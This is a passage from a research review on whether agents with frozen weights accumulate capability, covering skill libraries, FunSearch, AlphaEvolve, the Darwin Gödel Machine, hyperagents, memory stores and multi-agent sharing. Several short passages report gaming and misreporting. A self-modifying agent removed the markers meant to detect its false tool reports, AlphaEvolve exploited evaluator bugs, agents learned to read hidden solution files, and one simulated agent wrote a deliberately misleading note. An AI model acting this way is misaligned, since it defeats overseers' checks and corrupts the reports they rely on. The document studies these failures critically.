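| Golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| Compass | 18 | 26 |

The library mainly saved time here, since the agent succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it and in all 12 with it. It may have mattered more for harder goals. In the main experiment, the library made no clear difference to how soon the agent made wooden and stone tools. But the agent made a diamond tool only with the library, in one run out of three. Without the library, its discoveries tended to level off in the later stages.

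Wang and colleagues describe the agent's abilities as compounding. Their results are good evidence that these abilities accumulated, but the team did not measure whether each new skill took less effort to write than the last. Other parts of the system also mattered a great deal. The number of items fell by 93% when the tasks came in random order and by 73% without a copy of GPT-4 to check the results.

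The programs also somewhat helped a different agent. AutoGPT, a popular agent of the time, failed all 12 attempts at the four tasks on its own, but succeeded in four of 12 attempts with Voyager's library.

### Libraries that agents rarely reuse

A code library suits Minecraft because most advanced items require simpler ones. Problems in a mathematics benchmark may have much less in common. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether two mathematics systems reused what they had stored.

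LEGO-Prover writes proofs that a computer can check and stores lemmas, small proven results that might help with later proofs. It accumulated more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were in the model's input when it solved a problem. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. Counting edited lemmas that kept the same name adds only a few more cases of reuse.

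TroVE answers questions by writing Python programs, and it keeps a library of functions to reuse. It makes 15 attempts at each question and takes the most common answer. In five attempts it doesn't use the library, in five it creates a new function for the library, and in five it uses a function already there. After seven sets of questions, it had stored 15 functions. Two of them, which tested whether a number was prime or a perfect square, helped produce three correct solutions across 3,201 questions.

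LEGO-Prover and TroVE had both improved accuracy, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for a cause other than reuse. They stopped the systems from reusing anything and allowed them as many attempts as before. Without reuse, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem in a test of 12. TroVE's accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, including from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory. The original gains probably came from making many attempts, correcting errors and voting on the answer.

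Berlot-Attwell and colleagues studied only two systems, both with models that are now old, and the LEGO-Prover test was very small. They also suspected that the questions used to test TroVE were too varied for a library to help, and that standard Python libraries already covered what the questions had in common. Their results therefore do not rule out that agents can learn a useful library.

Two later studies support the criticism. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examines LEGO-Prover for looser reuse, in which a solution resembles a stored lemma without copying it. When the test for resemblance was so strict that it found no lemma used in more than one problem, it still found signs of lemma use in 30% to 40% of the solved problems. The lemmas seem to have helped mainly with the problems the system wrote them for.

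*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) gave a version of TroVE without a toolbox the same 15 attempts per question as the full system. This version scored 24%, double its originally reported score and slightly above the 22% reported for TroVE. The study also corrected a discrepancy in how TroVE chose its answers, so the two-point gap is only weak evidence that the toolbox hurt performance.

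A system designed to accumulate skills can also show a large gain without accumulating any during the test. In *CASCADE*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an agent for chemistry and materials science that succeeded on 93.3% of attempts with GPT-5, compared with 35.4% for a version that wrote and ran its code only once. They switched off the agent's memory tools for this test, so no skill could pass from one task to the next. A simpler version that could search the web and debug its code reached 89.7%.

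### Program search with a frozen model

Another approach is to keep improving one program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in *Nature* in late 2023. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that runs any candidate program and scores it. FunSearch stores working candidates in an archive. At each step, it takes a few good programs from the archive, shows them to a frozen language model in order of score and asks for a better one. The evaluator then scores the result.

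The selection rule favours programs with high scores and, when scores are similar, shorter programs. FunSearch also divides the archive into islands that develop separately, and periodically replaces the programs in the worst half of the islands with copies of good programs from the others. As in the experiments with partly connected groups of people, this keeps several lines of development going instead of only the current leader's.

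The cap set problem asks how many points one can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. A single search could require around a million model outputs, most of them useless, so the evaluator had to be fast and reliable.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can edit whole programs instead of one short function. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 required. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. Later that year, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved several, but it also exploited mistakes in evaluators.

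AlphaEvolve also made one calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by about 1%. Any ability the new models gain is in their weights, and a 1% saving would do little on its own to speed up the next improvement.

Within one problem, this kind of search is a clear ratchet, because the evaluator identifies the best program and the archive preserves it. It provides much less evidence about accumulation across problems, since a search for better matrix multiplication does not normally produce anything that speeds up a search for better point sets. Gains on any one problem must also stop if the search reaches the best possible answer.

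### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent is also a program, so the same kind of search can work on the agent itself. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests changes instead.

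The system starts with one coding agent in an archive. At each iteration, it picks an agent, examines that agent's past failures and writes an instruction for improving it. The agent then edits its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. The underlying language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a similar rule for choosing which agent to modify in a later system. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to

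1 / (1 + exp(−10(s − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores so far, and n is the number of working descendants it has produced directly. An agent whose score equals m but which already has four such descendants gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores ten percentage points lower but has none gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick it. This gives a mediocre agent a chance to lead to something better.

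After 80 iterations, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, the collection of real software issues, from 20% to 50%. Its changes included better file-editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose among them. Versions without the archive did worse, as did versions in which the agent making the changes never improved.

The SWE-bench score came from the same tasks that guided the search, so the gain on new tasks may have been smaller. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% for the tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% for the full benchmark, most of which was new to the system.

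In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop an agent from reporting results from tools it had never run. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports. Because a search like this can change the agent's code, it needs a verifier that the agent cannot edit.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains could plausibly compound because an agent that becomes better at programming should also become better at editing its own code. This link is much weaker outside programming, since learning to judge research papers does not teach an agent to improve software. The agent also could not change the step that decides what to improve.

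Zhang and colleagues removed that restriction with what they call a hyperagent, a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent changes the program, including its own code. The harness still controls which version to modify next and how to score the results, and the language models are frozen.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 in 80 iterations, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers then ran the system for 100 iterations on two other tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions, programs that score a simulated robot's movements so that it can learn from them. The table shows the median score from five runs on new test tasks.

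| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The agent learned less about reviewing papers than the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 suggests. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Accuracy figures in one hyperagent's notes imply that about half of the papers in its development set had been accepted, so random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The gain beyond learning the format was probably closer to 0.2.

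In the robot test, the starting score was above zero, and the agent had to design rewards for a new movement. The robot had walked forward during the search, but now it had to raise its body as high as possible. A simple reward for height made the robot stand tall and scored 0.348, but the best hyperagents usually designed rewards that made it jump. They had built up notes on which measurements the simulator provided and which ones would make a program fail. This accumulated knowledge is useful, though much of it concerns one simulator.

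The middle rows of the table report two ablations, tests that each remove one part of the system. In the first, the original meta agent made every change. In the second, each new hyperagent replaced the previous one, so the system could not return to an earlier version. Both did significantly worse than the full system on both tasks. The robot results are better evidence that both parts mattered, because a paper-review run that never fixed its format would stay at zero however good its judgments were.

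The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task, but the hyperagents did not need a person to adapt them.

### Carrying a better improver to new work

The most direct test of compounding is whether gains on earlier tasks speed up improvement on a new one. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots and gave it a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent unchanged, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much better the best of these was than the first. They also transferred each half of the hyperagent separately.

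| What they transferred | Median gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, the part that makes changes. The hyperagents had added features that could help with many kinds of work, such as a record of how each version performed and a memory file with lessons from earlier changes. In one entry, a hyperagent wrote that version 66 had accepted 94% of papers because the previous round had overcorrected, and it proposed clearer reasons for rejection. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar transfer test.

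This is good evidence that one round of improvement made the next one faster. But the first mathematics grader also scored zero because of its output format. A meta agent that had learned to notice and fix such problems would start with a large advantage, which might be a one-off gain.

Hyperagents with earlier experience also did better in a longer test, though the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers let the whole system keep changing for 200 iterations, these hyperagents reached 0.640 in mathematics grading, compared with 0.610 for those that started afresh. The experienced hyperagents improved faster early on, but the others had nearly caught up by the end.

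Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and scoring methods were fixed. They also compared systems by number of iterations, although later agents may have used more computing power per iteration. A stronger test would carry the same hyperagents through a series of new subjects, with a fixed amount of computing power for each, and check whether their rate of improvement kept rising.

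### Separating learning from selection

A score can also rise when an agent learns nothing. Suppose it writes unrelated drafts whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the harness keeps the best. The best score will average 50 after one draft, 67 after two, 80 after four and 90 after nine. All of this gain comes from selection, although it looks like learning that gradually slows down.

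*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate the two. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs for a simulated two-armed robot to do jobs such as stacking bowls on a cluttered table. In one series of sessions, the model repaired the previous program after seeing how it had performed. In another, the model started from scratch each session. The model made the same number of attempts in both series, and the researchers compared the programs on table layouts for which it had received no feedback.

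In all eight experiments with this control, the repaired programs did better on average than those rewritten from scratch. The difference was 15 percentage points per round. If neither method had an advantage, repair would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight. Part of the difference arose because repair started from the better of two first drafts, while each rewrite was a single fresh attempt.

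However, when Bai and colleagues compared only the best program from each series, repair produced the better one five times and rewriting three times. The rewrites varied widely, and in one experiment the worst succeeded on 4 of 45 layouts and the best on 44. Building on earlier work made a typical attempt more reliable, but its best result was not clearly better than what came from trying again and keeping the best program.

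Three further experiments added a series in which the model inherited the previous program and could practise with it, but did not see the harness's test results. These programs succeeded on 8.7 more of the 45 layouts than rewrites did. Showing the model the test results as well added only another 1.5 layouts. Most of the advantage seems to have come from the inherited program, although three experiments on one task are too few to be sure.

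Repair also had a limit, which depended mostly on the task. Programs that started badly improved more but ended at roughly the same level as those that started well. In nine attempts at stacking three bowls, Claude never produced a program that passed the final exam, partly because the robot occasionally knocked an object off the table or out of its work area. Claude saw these accidents in the feedback and reduced them, but never eliminated them.

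Once the model had finished writing the programs, three of them succeeded on 148 of 150 new layouts with no language model making decisions.

The hyperagent experiment also had a partial control for selection. The version with a fixed meta agent still produced many candidates and archived them, but it improved less, so selection alone cannot explain the full system's gains.

### Better agents and better improvers

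A system can gain a better agent without gaining a better way to improve it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat this distinction as essential in their survey of self-improving systems, *What Improves, Who Drives It*. In the invoice example, a better agent converts invoices with fewer errors, while a better improver finds more useful changes to the agent for the same effort. A rising score on invoices therefore does not show that the firm has a better improver.

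A researcher can compare the old and new improvers by giving both the same starting agent and budget, then measuring the gains. The hyperagent transfer test came close to this, but Liu and colleagues point out that producing equal numbers of candidates does not necessarily require the same resources.

The survey describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose developers found that an agent's current performance does not always predict how well its descendants will do. This is another reason for an archive to keep some lower-scoring agents.

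Liu and colleagues discuss two other systems that have been tested more directly. One is MetaRSI-v1, which can update the policies that guide its own improvement. In its second period of improvement, it gained 7.2 points with an updated improver and 4.9 with the old one. Over five periods, it gained 26.2 points with the updated improver and 20.7 with the old one. But the gains shrank over time with both improvers, and the comparison separately counted the resources used to update the improver. MetaRSI-v1 can also update models, so its results are not clear evidence of what a system can do with fixed weights.

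The other system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites an agent that does AI research. Its developers tested whether one of the resulting agents was better at improving research agents than the original improver. After three runs of 50 steps each, the two improvers ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, so the test was inconclusive.

The MetaRSI-v1 result shows why compounding can be hard to recognize. A better improver may make each gain larger than it would otherwise have been, but progress still slows if the remaining improvements become harder to find faster than the improver gets better. Only a comparison with the old improver then reveals that earlier progress is helping later progress.

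Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Across paper review and robot design, the average score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when the hyperagents could rewrite the rule and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. The hyperagents repeatedly rediscovered known search methods but did not find a better rule than the researchers' rule.

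### Can a tool library lose capability?

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe the growth of tool libraries as one-way, which they call "capability monotonicity". They argue that once a dangerous tool enters an agent's library and proves useful, it remains there in every later generation.

Whether a tool persists depends on the harness, though a security team can sensibly assume that a dangerous one will remain until someone removes it. In the hyperagent experiment without an archive, each new version replaced the last whether or not it was better, and the system made little progress. Even with an archive, some versions were worse than earlier ones. According to one hyperagent's notes, accuracy on paper review fell from 61% in version 64 to 52% in version 66. The archive still held version 64, so the system could return to it.

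An agent can also lose abilities even if it keeps every file. Voyager retrieved only five programs for each task. If a new program with a similar description pushed the right one into sixth place, the agent might fail at something it could do before. TroVE's results in number theory improved when it could no longer use its library.

A library therefore gains new capabilities without losing old ones only if the harness keeps old versions, tests new versions on both earlier and new tasks, and can still find the right program as the library grows.

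## Experiments that compare fixed weights with updated weights

When an agent solves a task, its developers can save the solution in a store, train the model on it, or do both. Comparing these options shows how much the agent can improve with the store alone and how much depends on changing the weights. A fair comparison would give each option the same tasks, feedback and computing power, but few experiments keep all three equal.

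The experiments use two main kinds of training. In fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good examples, such as its own successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds that scored well.

### An early comparison with small agents

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) studied chains of agents that were small neural networks rather than language models. In one version, the weights were frozen and each agent learned by updating its internal memory during a session. In the other, each agent started with random weights and learned through training. In both versions, new agents could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less often as they gained experience.

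On a digit-guessing task and a navigation task, both kinds of chain outperformed a single agent with as much experience as the whole chain. Cook and colleagues did not compare the two kinds with each other, so their results do not show which accumulates more.

The frozen agents' ability to build on what others had done also depended on earlier training, in which they had learned how to learn from a demonstrator. If that demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied too heavily on copying and later accumulated less.

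### Skill libraries with and without training

The clearest comparison using language models comes from web agents. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that practises in rounds. A small model attempts tasks on websites, and a stronger one, GPT-4o, turns groups of similar successes into programs that can call earlier programs. Every second round, the system merges duplicate programs and deletes those that agents no longer use. After each round, it fine-tunes the small model on its successful attempts.

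Two other systems with flat libraries, in which skills do not call each other, stopped improving around the second round. SCAFFOLD was still improving in the fifth round, when the experiment ended. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and on real websites that the agents had not practised on.

| System | WebArena | New websites |
|---|---|---|
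| SkillWeaver: flat library, no training | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| SkillRL: two-level library, with training | 31.6 | 26.3 |
| Fine-tuning without a library | 30.4 | – |
| SCAFFOLD without training | 34.7 | 34.0 |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7 | 43.5 |

Training added 8 points on WebArena and 9.5 on the new websites. But the plateau near round two occurred with the flat libraries, and He and colleagues give only a final score for SCAFFOLD without training, so the untrained version may also have levelled off early or may have kept improving more slowly. SkillRL trained its model and still levelled off after the third round, so changing the weights is not enough to prevent a plateau. The library's structure also matters, since SCAFFOLD's WebArena score fell to 36.4 when its programs could not call each other.

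Part of the gain came from learning to use the library. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same successful attempts but replaced each skill call with the clicks and typing it performed, the score was 38.6. The score was 42.7 when training also taught the model which skill to call and when.

All the systems had the same starting model, tasks and number of rounds, and GPT-4o wrote the skills for every system that learned them. He and colleagues conclude that extra computation cannot explain the differences, but they did not give every system the same amount, and fine-tuning needs more.

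### What training can erase

Training on new work can damage older abilities. In *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning*, Bi, Peng and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B learn science experiments, then household tasks, then online shopping. With training alone, its science score fell from 54.0 after the science stage to 24.6 after the shopping stage, below its starting score of 37.6. A version that combined training with a store of strategies scored 52.4 in science after both stages.

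The store alone was safe, but it raised the average score by less than a point in a longer test on science tasks. The combined system gained about 23 points by the end of that test.

This comparison favoured training. The store contained short outlines of experts' solutions, while training used the experts' individual actions. Unlike the version with training alone, the combined system also practised old examples while learning new ones, so the experiment cannot show whether the strategies or the repeated practice prevented the forgetting. Repeated practice itself requires a store of old examples.

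### Training on solutions that other agents have checked

*The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system in which agents produce their own training material. The agents, small models of different kinds, worked as a group on mostly mathematical problems. A solution entered the shared memory only if every other agent accepted it, and the agents favored solutions that were clear as well as correct. After collecting 1,024 accepted solutions, the system fine-tuned the models on them. The table shows the average score across four benchmarks. Its first row is calculated from the models' individual results.

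| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original models | 41.5 |
| POLIS | 54.8 |
| POLIS without training | 45.5 |
| POLIS without shared memory | 49.6 |
| POLIS without checking by other agents | 37.8 |

Without training, the group gained about 4 points instead of 13. Removing the checks left the models worse than when they started. Training can make both mistakes and good solutions permanent, so a system that updates its weights still needs a verifier.

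Zhuang does not report giving these versions equal computing power. The versions may also have practised on different problems, because the system adjusted the difficulty to the agents' performance. The ablation is good evidence that training mattered in POLIS, but the models had 1 to 4 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at using a shared memory without training.

### Learning to work with a long history

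Accumulated experience can also hinder an agent. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gave agents up to 40 ordinary tasks in a row without clearing the conversation or deleting the files they had made. The tasks came from existing benchmarks for personal assistants and programmers. For comparison, the agents also did each task in a fresh session.

Persistence saved effort but did not make the agents noticeably more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with or without it, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. All three wrote 20% to 60% less output when working in sequence, partly because they reused scripts and information about the code.

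Some of the reused scripts contained hidden mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and it was reused in later tasks without a check for more. Runs with fixed limits of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The two groups may have differed in other ways too.

On the programming tasks, increasing the context window from 200,000 to a million tokens left more room for history but lowered all three models' scores when they did the tasks in sequence.

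Froger and colleagues then trained another model, Muse Glimmer-30B, to work in long sessions. Each training run began with about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, followed by six new tasks. The model earned rewards for each task and for how well the later tasks went. All the training used personal-assistant tasks, but the table shows the model's success rate on programming tasks.

| Training | Fresh sessions | In sequence | Difference |
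|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 25.6 | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3 | 24.4 | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6 | 41.3 | −6.3 |
| Six tasks without a long history | 47.6 | 36.9 | −10.7 |
| Six tasks after a long history | 48.0 | 42.0 | −6.0 |

Ordinary training on single tasks did not narrow the gap. Practice with a long history accounted for most of the improvement, while training on sequences mainly made the agent more efficient. The trained agent also kept testing its code late in a session, when the untrained agent had almost stopped.

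All the kinds of training started from the same model and used the same 9,600 tasks. Computing power is harder to match, because a model that starts with a long history has to process more text. The rewards also differed slightly, but a version that based each task's reward only on that task's result did almost as well.

The fresh-session scores rose by only about 2 points, so the training had improved the model's ability to work with what earlier tasks left behind more than its general programming ability. Even after this training, the model was more accurate when it started each programming task in a fresh session.

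A long session can also help an agent learn to cheat. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded, a faulty setup let agents find the correct solutions in hidden files. Agents working in sequence learned to look there and reached 100% success by the third task, while agents in fresh sessions never used the hidden solutions.

### Rewriting prompts instead of training

Leaving the weights fixed is sometimes the better choice. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that improves only a system's written instructions, or prompts. A model reads records of several attempts, along with comments on what went wrong, and rewrites one prompt. If the new version does better on a small batch of tasks, the method tests it more widely. The method can build on any version that gives the best result on at least one task, not just the best version overall, unless another version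 makes it redundant.

"GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning" compares GEPA, which revises prompts while the weights stay fixed, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that updates the weights. On six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, the average score rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with GEPA and to 48.9 with GRPO. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per benchmark, including those for testing new prompts, and GRPO used 24,000.

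GEPA scored higher on five of the six benchmarks. Its largest advantage was on questions that required searching several documents, where a prompt could explain how to look for missing information. GRPO scored higher on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 38% to 32%, a difference of only about two problems out of 30.

Both methods had the same training tasks, but GEPA used error messages and explanations from each attempt, while GRPO used only a score. Feedback that an invoice agent gave refunds the wrong sign, for example, is much more useful than a score of zero. GEPA's success is therefore strong evidence that written feedback can improve a frozen model's performance a lot in few attempts. It is weaker evidence about how well each method could eventually perform, because reinforcement learning often uses many more than 24,000 attempts.

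Bi and colleagues used the same model and found that a store of strategies barely helped. Their tasks were different, and their system stored strategies without testing them first, whereas GEPA tested every new prompt before using it.

### Can one model use another's store?

Unlike files, weight changes usually cannot be transferred from one model to another. A firm that switches models generally has to repeat the training, although it can reuse the examples.

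*Learning on the Job* reports a direct test of moving a store between models. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each built up rules while handling 97 simulated banking requests, with corrections after failures. The researchers then froze both stores and let each model read the other's. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | No store | Building its own store | Reading the other's store |
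|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | 39.7 | 31.4 |

Both models gained from the other's store. The figures for building a store understate how useful a model's own store is, because they include the first attempts, when the agent had little or nothing to read. But even on its fourth and last attempt at each request, Mistral Large succeeded only 23.7% of the time with its own rules, which was still less often than with Sonnet's store.

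The difference between the two directions came mostly from how many requests each store could help the other model solve. Sonnet had solved 49 requests that Mistral could not solve alone, and Mistral had solved only seven that Sonnet could not. With the other's store, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts at those requests.

These results do not show whether the rules help with new kinds of request, because the readers faced the same requests that the writers had worked on. The researchers ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system. They also cite earlier work in which a model performed worse with another model's memory than with none, because the memory recorded the writer's habits along with useful knowledge.

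Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that Qwen3-8B had developed and tested them on a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts it had developed itself. On the two mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's prompts added only about 2 points on average, while GPT-4.1 Mini's own added 8. Advice about how to do a particular task seems to have transferred better between the models than advice about how to reason.

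### Whether the gains outlast the model

Suppose a model solves 40% of a firm's tasks alone and 55% with its store, and a new model solves 60% alone. If the store also adds 15 points to the new model's score, the firm can reach 75%. If the new model's weights already contain everything in the store, the firm gets 60% with or without it, which is more than the old model solved with the store. If the store lowers the new model's score, the firm would do better to delete it.

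Private or local knowledge is the most likely to stay useful as models improve. Even a better model has to be given information such as how one firm's old accounting program records refunds. In *Learning on the Job*, where success depended on one bank's rules, corrections added 14.9 points for Sonnet and 10.6 for Mistral, even though Sonnet started out much better. General advice is more likely to become unnecessary, which fits the finding that expert-written skills helped least in subjects that the models' training probably already covered well.

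The long-run advantage depends on how much survives each change. Let G be the advantage that new artifacts add while one model is in use, and s the share of the existing advantage that carries over to the next. Over many changes of model, the store's advantage approaches

G / (1 − s)

If the store adds 10 points (G) between model changes, on a scale with no maximum, its advantage approaches 20 points when half carries over to each new model and 100 when nine-tenths does. If developers release models twice as often, the store has half as long to grow between changes. If that halves G to 5, the two limits fall to 10 and 50.

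A low s does not always mean that the firm has lost capability, because the new model may do the same things without help. To tell the difference, a researcher could carry one store through several model releases and test each new model with the old store, with no store, and with a new store it built in a fixed time. The old store would be worth keeping if the model did better with it than with either alternative.

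## Experiments with groups of agents that share artifacts

Several agents can fill a shared store of artifacts faster than one, and running extra copies of a model takes no training. Larger populations sometimes give people an advantage, and a firm could gain a similar one by running more agents, but only if the agents can use each other's work and the extra copies contribute something the first would have missed.

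### Three agents with one skill library

*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested sharing in Minecraft. Groups of three frozen agents played for 30 game days, each in its own copy of the same world and without a set task. At the end of each day, each agent wrote or revised programs, which the other two could use immediately. Every two days, the model merged the group's written lessons, combining duplicates and resolving contradictions.

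With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the library available to each agent grew to about 132 programs, about 44 of which the agent had written itself. With every model tested, 62% to 65% of the programs that agents ran came from another agent. If agents had chosen programs at random, the share would have been about two-thirds, so they showed little preference for their own programs.

The table shows how many of 30 agents reached each milestone. Players need diamond tools to mine obsidian, a material they use to build a portal to a region called the Nether.

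| What the agents shared | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Nether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and merged lessons | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Programs and unmerged lessons | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 21 | 2 | 1 |

Sharing seems to have helped with the hardest goals, but the evidence is weak. Even if we treat every agent as independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as six against two about a quarter of the time.

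Agents that shared unmerged lessons did worse than agents that shared nothing. Yuan and colleagues suspect that repeated accounts of the same failure crowded out the rule an agent needed. In Liu's chains, by contrast, agents did better with complete records than with summaries, but those records covered only a few short games. *CORAL* (2026) prompts its agents to merge their notes after every ten evaluations and to cite specific attempts as evidence for each conclusion.

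Yuan and colleagues also tried larger groups, using the weaker model GLM-5.3-Flash. None of these groups obtained obsidian in 30 days, and with twice the time, it took until day 54. Adding agents did not make up for a weak model here, but smaller benefits of group size cannot be detected with a milestone that no group reaches.

### Who sees whose work

In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024), six GPT-3.5 agents played a game in which they combined items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. In some groups, every agent saw the whole group's combinations, while in others the agents worked in pairs and occasionally visited another pair.

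The changing pairs discovered more items than the fully connected groups, as partly connected groups of people had done, but only when the researchers automatically gave each agent its neighbours' discoveries. When agents had to read about a discovery and repeat it themselves, the two arrangements did equally well. The agents were slow to copy, especially in the fully connected groups, where they had more to read. GPT-3.5 is an old model and, working alone, did no better than random guessing, so a current model might copy more reliably and benefit more from partial separation.

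Copying whoever does best can also spread behaviour that hurts the group. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates users who adopt whichever agent earned the most for its owner. The agents play games in which each player gains by being selfish, but the group does better when its members cooperate. Selfish agents took over all three games in groups of 64, while cooperation partly survived in two of the games in groups of four. These games did not test skills, but they show why a firm should judge a guide by its effect on the whole group's work.

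### Lineages of notes in TerraLingua

In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin put 20 agents in a simulated world where they had to find food. Each agent could spend energy to produce offspring, and it died after 100 time steps or when it ran out of energy, whichever came first. The agents carried only a short memory from one step to the next, but they could leave written notes for others to read, edit, carry away or destroy. All the agents used the same frozen model with 32 billion parameters.

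To find out whether notes built on each other, the researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the information each agent had when it wrote a note. Claude identified the earlier notes that the agent had reused, changed or referred to, and the researchers kept only the links in which Claude was at least 70% confident. A lineage's depth is the length of its longest chain of these links. In one lineage, agents gathered scattered advice into a survival guide that later agents extended.

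The table shows averages over five runs for five of the eight conditions. The last column is the population's lifetime divided by the depth of its deepest lineage, which gives only a rough rate.

| Condition | Lifetime (steps) | Deepest lineage | Steps per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version: scarce food, short memory | 1,671 | 175 | 9.6 |
| No encouragement to choose goals | 1,590 | 152 | 10.5 |
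| Scarce food, longer memory | 755 | 200 | 3.8 |
| Plentiful food, longer memory | 419 | 102 | 4.1 |
| Notes invisible after writing | 2,251 | 51 | 44 |

Lineages were much shallower when agents could not see the notes, which is good evidence that visible notes helped ideas build on each other. But a depth of 51 is surprisingly high for agents that could not read notes. Some of those links probably came from spoken messages or the writers' own memories, and some may be Claude's mistakes.

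In *TerraLingua*, populations with plentiful food became more aggressive and territorial and died out sooner. The table suggests that this explains their shallower lineages, because the two conditions with longer memory differed only in food and added links at nearly the same rate. The paper instead attributes the shallower lineages to agents rarely building on earlier work. Agents encouraged to be creative wrote more notes but neglected to eat, and their populations died out even sooner, after 108 steps on average.

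Deep lineages do not show that the agents became more capable. The researchers' measure of complexity combines how rare a note's words are, how poorly the note compresses, how unpredictable it is to a language model and how deeply its sentences nest. A note can score higher on all four without being more useful. Populations lasted longest when no agent could read the notes, perhaps because the agents had less to process. Some notes were deliberately misleading, such as one agent's warning that food was scarce in the south, which it wrote so that others would stay away.

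### A store that decays

Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave groups of three agents a shared text store that slowly decayed. The agents started each of 100 rounds with no memory and a prompt to explore and play. A few rounds after a text was stored, its letters began to change at random, and after about 16 rounds the harness deleted it. An idea could last longer only if an agent read it and wrote it down again.

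In ten runs, agents regularly used some invented names for most of the 100 rounds. Jones and Hauert excluded terms that appeared in more than one run, because the models might have produced those without the store. This filter still left ordinary words such as "Earth" and "User" among the terms supposedly unique to one run.

The groups managed their stores differently. Some wrote new summaries every round. Two groups created hundreds of entries with elaborate titles and never reread about 40% of the text they wrote.

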